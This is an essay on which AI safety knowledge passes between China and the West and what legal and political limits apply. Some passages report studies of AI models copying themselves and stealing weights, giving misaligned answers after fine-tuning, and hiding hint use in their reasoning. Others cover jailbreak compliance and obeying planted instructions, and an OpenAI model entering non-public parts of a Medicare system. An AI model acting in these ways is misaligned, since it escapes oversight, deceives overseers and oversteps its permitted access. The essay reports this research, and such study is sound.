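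The disagreement therefore depends on what China would do without the technique. If its armed forces would use AI in weapons anyway, making that AI safer reduces the danger to everyone. If they are waiting until AI is reliable, sharing the technique could lead them to deploy those weapons sooner. The misgivings CSET found suggest that poor reliability holds some projects back. But the procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues examined are more recent and show the military trying to buy AI now. That weakens the case for withholding safety techniques, though a procurement request does not show that the military has a working system or trusts it in battle.

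### Four techniques

Training from human feedback is the clearest example of a technique with both uses. RAND notes that it could train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. It makes models more useful but doesn't stop users from tricking them into breaking their rules. By Sheehan's standard, it would have been a poor choice to share with a rival when it was new. There is nothing left to withhold now, because the 2023 paper that Bucknall and colleagues cite as evidence that the method improves both safety and performance came from a team at Peking University.

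*Interpretability* research examines a model's internals to work out how it produces its answers. It could eventually provide evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. RAND warns that in a few cases interpretability discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs, which are no safer but help developers who lack advanced chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls. This is a real drawback, but it seems to be occasional and hard to predict. Most interpretability work would probably pass Sheehan's test, but no researcher could guarantee that a particular project would.

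Tests for dangerous abilities are the hardest case. Sheehan considers methods for such testing one of the most valuable things the two countries could share, but acknowledges that testing for an ability can be hard to separate from building it. For example, a developer could use a test of hacking skills to train a model to hack.

As with tests for biological weapons, each side could keep its questions and answers to itself and share only its methods. A model trained on a test's questions will score too high, and both sides need ways to detect this. Bucknall and colleagues suggest cooperating on problems of this kind. They also mention early evidence that a secure computing environment can keep test data private during an evaluation.

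*Filtering of training data* means removing dangerous material, such as instructions for making a pathogen, before a model can learn from it. None of these authors rates it, but their reasoning suggests that the general method is fairly safe to share, because it is meant to remove an ability. The filter itself is more sensitive, because software that finds dangerous documents in order to delete them could also be used to collect them. Developers also use similar software to select high-quality text, which makes models more capable.

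For the last two techniques, the general method is usually safe to share, but the details needed to apply it are dangerous. Export controls can roughly separate the two, whereas funding bans and lists of institutions treat discussing how to design a fair test the same as sharing the answers.

### Locks on nuclear warheads

The best-known precedent for making a rival's technology safer is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) describes it as essentially a switch in the firing circuit. Most of these switches disable themselves after too many wrong codes, and some set off a small explosion that makes the warhead useless.

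The United States first wanted the locks for its own weapons in Europe. President Kennedy feared that an ally might seize a weapon or a disturbed soldier might try to fire one. According to the National Security Archive, he stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install locks. In June 1962, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* recorded his decision to buy them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The locks made Kennedy more willing to send weapons abroad, an effect much like that of the brakes in the driving comparison.

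The United States shared basic designs for nuclear warhead locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidents, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the warheads. According to RAND, earlier contact between the two sides' experts also helped. Officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had shared ideas about such safeguards but not the technology.

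Later governments were more cautious. In the early 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to share the locks with China because its experts feared that sharing them would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American systems worked.

American officials debated helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons after its first nuclear tests in 1998, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many government nuclear experts were in favour because they considered Pakistan's weapons among the most vulnerable to terrorists, but State Department officials and others concluded that helping would be illegal. Some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons. RAND also raises the concern that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch readiness.

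Pakistan had doubts too, and suspected that American locks might contain a hidden "kill switch". The United States instead spent almost $100 million over six years on training and on equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistan often would not show the Americans where or how it used the equipment.

### The part secrecy law played

American law calls secret information about nuclear weapons "Restricted Data". Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*, the government may share it with other countries only in the cases set out in the Code's section on international cooperation. To receive information for improving its weapons, a country must already have made substantial progress in developing them and must contribute to mutual defence with the United States. Britain meets these conditions but the Soviet Union did not, so what the Americans told Moscow in the 1960s presumably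 fell outside the definition of Restricted Data.

In October 1994 Congress added an exception that does not require an alliance. The President may share information needed to control and account for nuclear weapons, or to verify a treaty, under a formal agreement with the other country. The exchange must promote the security of both countries without creating an "unreasonable risk". NASA must meet a stricter "no risk" standard before working with China.

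The exception might have covered locks for Pakistan, so domestic secrecy law was probably not the only legal obstacle. Officials also cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which forbids helping countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. China is one of the five, but Pakistan is not. The reasons Sanger and Broad report for the refusal to help China concern risk rather than law.

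Governments have also found ways around the rules when they wanted to. From the early 1970s, French scientists described their warhead designs to Americans, who told them whether they were on the right track. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia declassified some warhead information to exchange safety advice faster. Lewis (2007) recalls in *No PALs For Paks* that a friend proposed declassifying basic information about the locks on nuclear weapons in 1999, after a military coup in Pakistan. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, called the secrecy objection "nonsense" and wanted to help every country that had such weapons prevent their unauthorised use.

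### Where the comparison fails

Training from human feedback changes the model itself and makes it better at many tasks, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon does not make the weapon more powerful. In this respect, the nuclear comparison understates the risk of sharing AI safety techniques. It works better for verification tools, which do not change the model.

The comparison with nuclear weapon locks can also make sharing AI safety research look less useful than it is. American engineers already had a working lock and lost little by explaining the idea. Nobody yet knows how to keep very capable AI safe, so a country that refuses to work with a rival on the problem may delay its own solution.

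Governments can detect nuclear progress more easily than progress in AI. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces of a secret Soviet bomb test. By contrast, DeepSeek's low-cost models surprised many people. If Americans shared a safety technique with China, they might not find out for some time whether a Chinese developer had used it to build a more capable model.

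Secrecy is also much less effective for AI safety research than it was for the locks on nuclear warheads. Governments controlled the warheads and could classify how the locks worked, whereas AI safety researchers publish many of their methods. A Chinese military engineer can read a public paper on how models deceive their users, whether or not American rules allowed a Berkeley professor to help write it.

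## Which safety knowledge still crosses, and by what route

Published safety knowledge still moves between China and the West in both directions. Unpublished knowledge mostly does not, sometimes because of the law but more often because its owner does not want to share it or does not trust the people who would receive it.

### Published methods

One training method has passed between China and the West twice. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a machine could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of its attempts, the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A team at Peking University adapted the method in the 2023 paper *Safe RLHF*. In the usual version, developers train a scoring model on people's choices, then train the main model to earn high scores. A single score is a problem when raters must choose between a helpful but dangerous answer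 and a harmless but useless one. The Peking team asked raters about helpfulness and harm separately, trained a scoring model for each, and then trained the main model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The penalty for harm rose when the model exceeded the limit and fell when it stayed below.

The same group published BeaverTails, a set of more than 330,000 question-and-answer pairs that people had labelled as safe or harmful. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used BeaverTails and data from *Safe RLHF* as two of the tests for WildGuard, its open tool for recognising harmful requests and answers. This exchange relied only on papers and data that anyone could download, so it required no export licence or visa.

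A Fudan University study borrowed a Western testing method and reached a more alarming result. OpenAI and Google had tested whether their models could copy themselves and rated the risk as low. In December 2024 the Fudan team wrote that it had followed the companies' methodology with two open models. Meta's Llama 3.1 made a working copy of itself in half of the trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in nine out of ten. The title, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, overstates this result, because the researchers gave the models the tools and told them to make a copy, and the weights were already on the machine. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a broader set of tests that also covers stealing weights from a protected server and obtaining money and computers. The models it tested could do many of the individual steps but struggled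 with the hardest ones.

These cases show that researchers use each other's safety methods, but not how often. The best citation figures cover science in general, where Chinese researchers cite American work less than they used to.

### Models tested without their makers

Western safety researchers now routinely experiment on Chinese open-weight models. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, such as the claim that AI should enslave people. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

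Researchers outside OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o through a paid service but could not examine or change its internal activity, as they could with Qwen. Later that year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen models with as few as half a billion parameters. In a companion paper, they found a pattern in one Qwen model's internal activity that accompanied the bad answers. Suppressing the pattern eliminated most of those answers.

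American companies also use Chinese models for comparison. In a 2025 study, Anthropic tested whether the reasoning that models write out is an honest account of how they reach their answers. Its researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned using the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

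The US government also tests Chinese models this way. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The center ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own servers, so it did not need the company's help. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

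The centre is not neutral, because the Trump administration had told it in the July 2025 AI plan to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. But anyone who doubts the 94% figure can download the same weights and run a similar test, which is not possible with most American models.

Chinese researchers have less to work with. Most American frontier models are closed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A Fudan team can examine the internals of Llama, or of the open model OpenAI released in August 2025, but not those of Claude. The companies' terms, not export law, stop the team from sending questions to closed models such as Claude, since using a model on an American server does not normally count as an export.

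Distrust makes those terms unlikely to loosen. ABC News reports that the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and that China has accused the United States of wanting a monopoly. A company would have trouble telling a safety tester from someone trying to copy its model's abilities, because both may send the model thousands of varied questions and record the answers.

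US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that American companies should develop more open models to compete with China's. If they do, Chinese safety researchers will have more to study. China's draft export rules of October 2026 could reduce the supply of Chinese models to Western researchers, at least for models good at finding software flaws.

### Risk frameworks

In a risk framework, a developer or regulator sets out which dangers to look for, how to test for them and what to do if a test goes badly. Chinese frameworks have clearly drawn on Western ones, or at least arrived at the same design soon afterwards. Seven months after companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments that also covered adversarial testing and openness about models' limits.

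In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed framework. For each danger, a developer sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that a model must not cross. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies with similar thresholds in 2023 and 2024. The laboratory also tested recent models against the framework. None crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most also crossed the yellow line for help with biological and chemical weapons.

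Western borrowing from China is harder to document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the September 2025 second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework as one of the main new governance documents. This shows Western experts read the framework, but it isn't evidence that any Western government or company copied it.

The most direct attempt to connect the two sides' documents is the glossary by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. It gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, so that negotiators can see where the same word means different things. The glossary came out in August 2024 and was last updated in January 2026. According to the essay in China Focus, it is more precise than any terminology the US government has produced, but nobody has the job of passing its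 definitions on to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law does not prevent the institute from reading a public document. The essay also notes that in Washington, the researchers who attend dialogues with China and the analysts who brief Congress on AI mostly work in separate circles.

### Hazardous test material

Only a less sensitive form of this material is public. In 2024 an American-led team released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The team left out the most dangerous facts and asked about closely related knowledge instead, partly to avoid releasing information under export controls. A laboratory in Shanghai can therefore download WMDP as easily as one in Boston. Because of these omissions, a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make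 a weapon.

By contrast, SecureBio, an American non-profit, did not publish all 322 questions in its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. A test like this is much more informative about danger. In 2025 expert virologists answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model scored almost 44%.

There is no public sign that American and Chinese testers have exchanged unpublished questions of this kind. American export controls and China's ban on disclosing software flaws would stop many such exchanges. But repealing both would probably change little, because the people who write these tests also keep them from most of their compatriots. They do so because they fear misuse and because a test loses its value once its questions end up in a model's training data.

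### Incident reports

Companies sometimes publish their own failures. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of a system that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. A Chinese developer can read that disclosure and check whether its own models might do the same. But it can't get the log of the model's steps from a public statement, and that log would be more useful.

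The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could carry more detail, but it is meant for emergencies. The US had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Medicare case might not qualify, since it did no known damage and happened in a third country.

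Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation might begin with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow progress, EconoTimes reports.

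The law is a fairly small obstacle to a company reporting a failure to a rival country, as long as the report leaves out users' details and state secrets. But competitors, regulators and possibly customers' lawyers could use the report against the company, and no American or Chinese law appears to protect it from that.

### Know-how

Practical knowledge crosses mainly when people change jobs or meet. China Focus traces several careers through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in Oxford. Brian Tse, a former affiliate, founded Concordia AI in Beijing. Fynn Heide, who worked at the centre, co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Jade Leung went from the centre to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.

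The essay argues that such ties would survive even if governments closed any one channel. That is plausible for people who already know each other. But the network needs newcomers, and most of its current members built their careers before the restrictions of 2025 and 2026. Its members also mostly work on policy and testing, and are not the company engineers whom China's travel limits and employers' confidentiality agreements hold back.

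### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official round of talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, ended without an agreement or a joint statement. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

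China and the United States agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the new channels as having "uncertain promise". Chow reported that the governments had announced few details by July. Concern had grown in both capitals since April, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

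The first session took place on 20 September 2026 in space lent by JPMorgan at its New York headquarters. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, according to Stanciuc. Bessent presented the incident alert as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although China has long wanted to discuss them. China's demand to do so had divided the delegations in Geneva, but this time the two sides reached an agreement within a week without settling it.

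Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry describing the session as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. That explains why Treasury Secretary Bessent led talks about AI safety. The Wolf Amendment's ban does not bind the Treasury, but he was more likely chosen because he already ran the trade talks. The drawback for safety is that trade negotiators know little about testing models, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the dialogue.

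Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later. Besides the dialogue and the incident channel, the two governments agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese one uses the ordinary term and says "in November 2026". Neither government defined what counts as an incident.

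The White House science office has mostly commented from outside the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, welcomed dialogue but wrote on X that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position would not rule out sharing test methods, but it makes a common standard for releasing models unlikely.

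Describing what the Americans wanted next, Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most promising item for safety researchers because it covers unpublished know-how. A week later, EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the plans did not mention it.

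Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. If Beijing reads the agreement the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives no details of how either side would check the other's compliance. Trump publicly opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

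It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting of experts. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but the results he listed afterwards concerned military decisions and trade, not model testing. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In two and a half years, official talks have produced promises about weapons and a channel for warnings, but have not yet led to any known transfer of technical safety knowledge. No American statute bars a general discussion of testing, provided that the right department pays for it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be almost impossible. But Sacks said the two presidents only needed to "create political space" by admitting that AI was dangerous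 to both countries, and they seem to have done roughly that.

### Track-two dialogues

Unofficial meetings continued while the governments were not talking. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have met five times since October 2023, first at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The red lines from the Beijing meeting in March 2024 included helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, both attended. Each has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

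China Focus argues that these dialogues have influence because the participants also advise their governments. That influence is hard to prove, but some research shows signs of it. Fudan's test of whether models could copy themselves appeared nine months after the Beijing statement. It examined one of the abilities the statement had named and used the same term, "red line".

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua that produced the glossary began earlier, in October 2019. It had held twelve rounds by 2026, with delegations totalling nearly 40 experts. It deals with AI and national security, so its participants are more often former officials than computer scientists.

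Two other projects each involved many countries. In April 2025 the government of Singapore hosted a conference that led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the statement with 88 signatories. It divides the field into assessing the risks of a system, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also lists subjects on which even competitors would gain from sharing results. Its contributors included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, alongside Bengio and the American computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dawn Song. Researchers in each country can learn from it which problems the others consider unsolved, though a list of priorities contains little new science.

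The *International AI Safety Report* includes Chinese experts in a regular assessment of the evidence. Bengio chairs it and the British government provides its staff. For the first full edition, in January 2025, China nominated Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the advisory panel, and Yao and Zhang served as senior advisers. The report summarises published research, so it seldom reveals anything secret. It is more useful for getting Chinese and Western experts to agree on what the research shows.

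On 10 March 2026, the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan to compare how each country regulates frontier AI and discuss international coordination. The Pentagon listed Fudan that July, but the same meeting would still have been legal afterwards as long as no funder that uses the list paid for it.

In the *China Focus* essay, Li concludes that research cooperation on AI governance has intensified while policy cooperation has collapsed. The claim about research is true of meetings and joint statements, but it is less convincing for technical work, where the number of joint AI papers has only held steady. The claim about policy became outdated within months, when Trump and Xi agreed to the new dialogue.

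### Why the law lets these meetings happen

The organisers of track-two dialogues avoid each of the main restrictions, whether or not they planned it that way.

Exchanges paid for with *private money* avoid the funding bans, because a professor who attends on a charity's budget does not use a federal grant. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. China Focus urges Congress not to make research funding depend on avoiding Chinese colleagues.

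Most export controls do not apply to public results. The participants discuss published research and issue a public statement. They would have to be more careful if someone from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, now on the Entity List, asked an American for unpublished code. Sanctions law rarely matters, because the main Chinese safety institutions are not on the Treasury's strictest list.

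None of the five International Dialogues took place in the United States, so graduates of a Chinese university with military ties did not have to satisfy American visa rules to attend. They still needed a British or Italian visa for three of the meetings and, if they worked for a state institution, their employer's permission to travel.

The participants in these meetings speak only for themselves and cannot commit a government to anything, which makes it easier to talk but limits what the talks can achieve. Neither agency that the Wolf Amendment binds organises the meetings.

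The remaining risk for Americans at universities is that someone reviewing a Pentagon grant might treat a joint statement like a joint paper and ask about a signatory from Fudan. A professor who depends on such grants could reasonably decide to attend the meeting but not sign.

### What crosses, by kind of knowledge

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. It lists open and unreleased weights separately because the law and the companies treat them very differently.

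| Kind of knowledge | Main route | Main legal limit | Does it cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and risk frameworks | Papers, public data and translations | American funding bans, which affect writing together but not reading | Yes, in both directions |
| Open weights and public code | Downloads | None on most models now, though China's draft export rules could add one | Yes, with more frontier models coming from China |
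| Unreleased weights | None known | Licences for listed partners, and possibly Chinese export licences | No, mainly because companies keep them secret |
| Hazardous test material | Public substitutes such as WMDP | Export controls on biological and cyber information | Almost never in full, because of both law and secrecy |
| Incident reports | Companies' public disclosures, with a government channel agreed but not known to have been used | Chinese rules on secrets, personal data and software flaws | Only in outline, mainly because of secrecy and distrust |
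| Know-how | Dialogues, visits and researchers who change jobs | Visa rules and China's limits on travel | Some, mostly among academics and policy experts |
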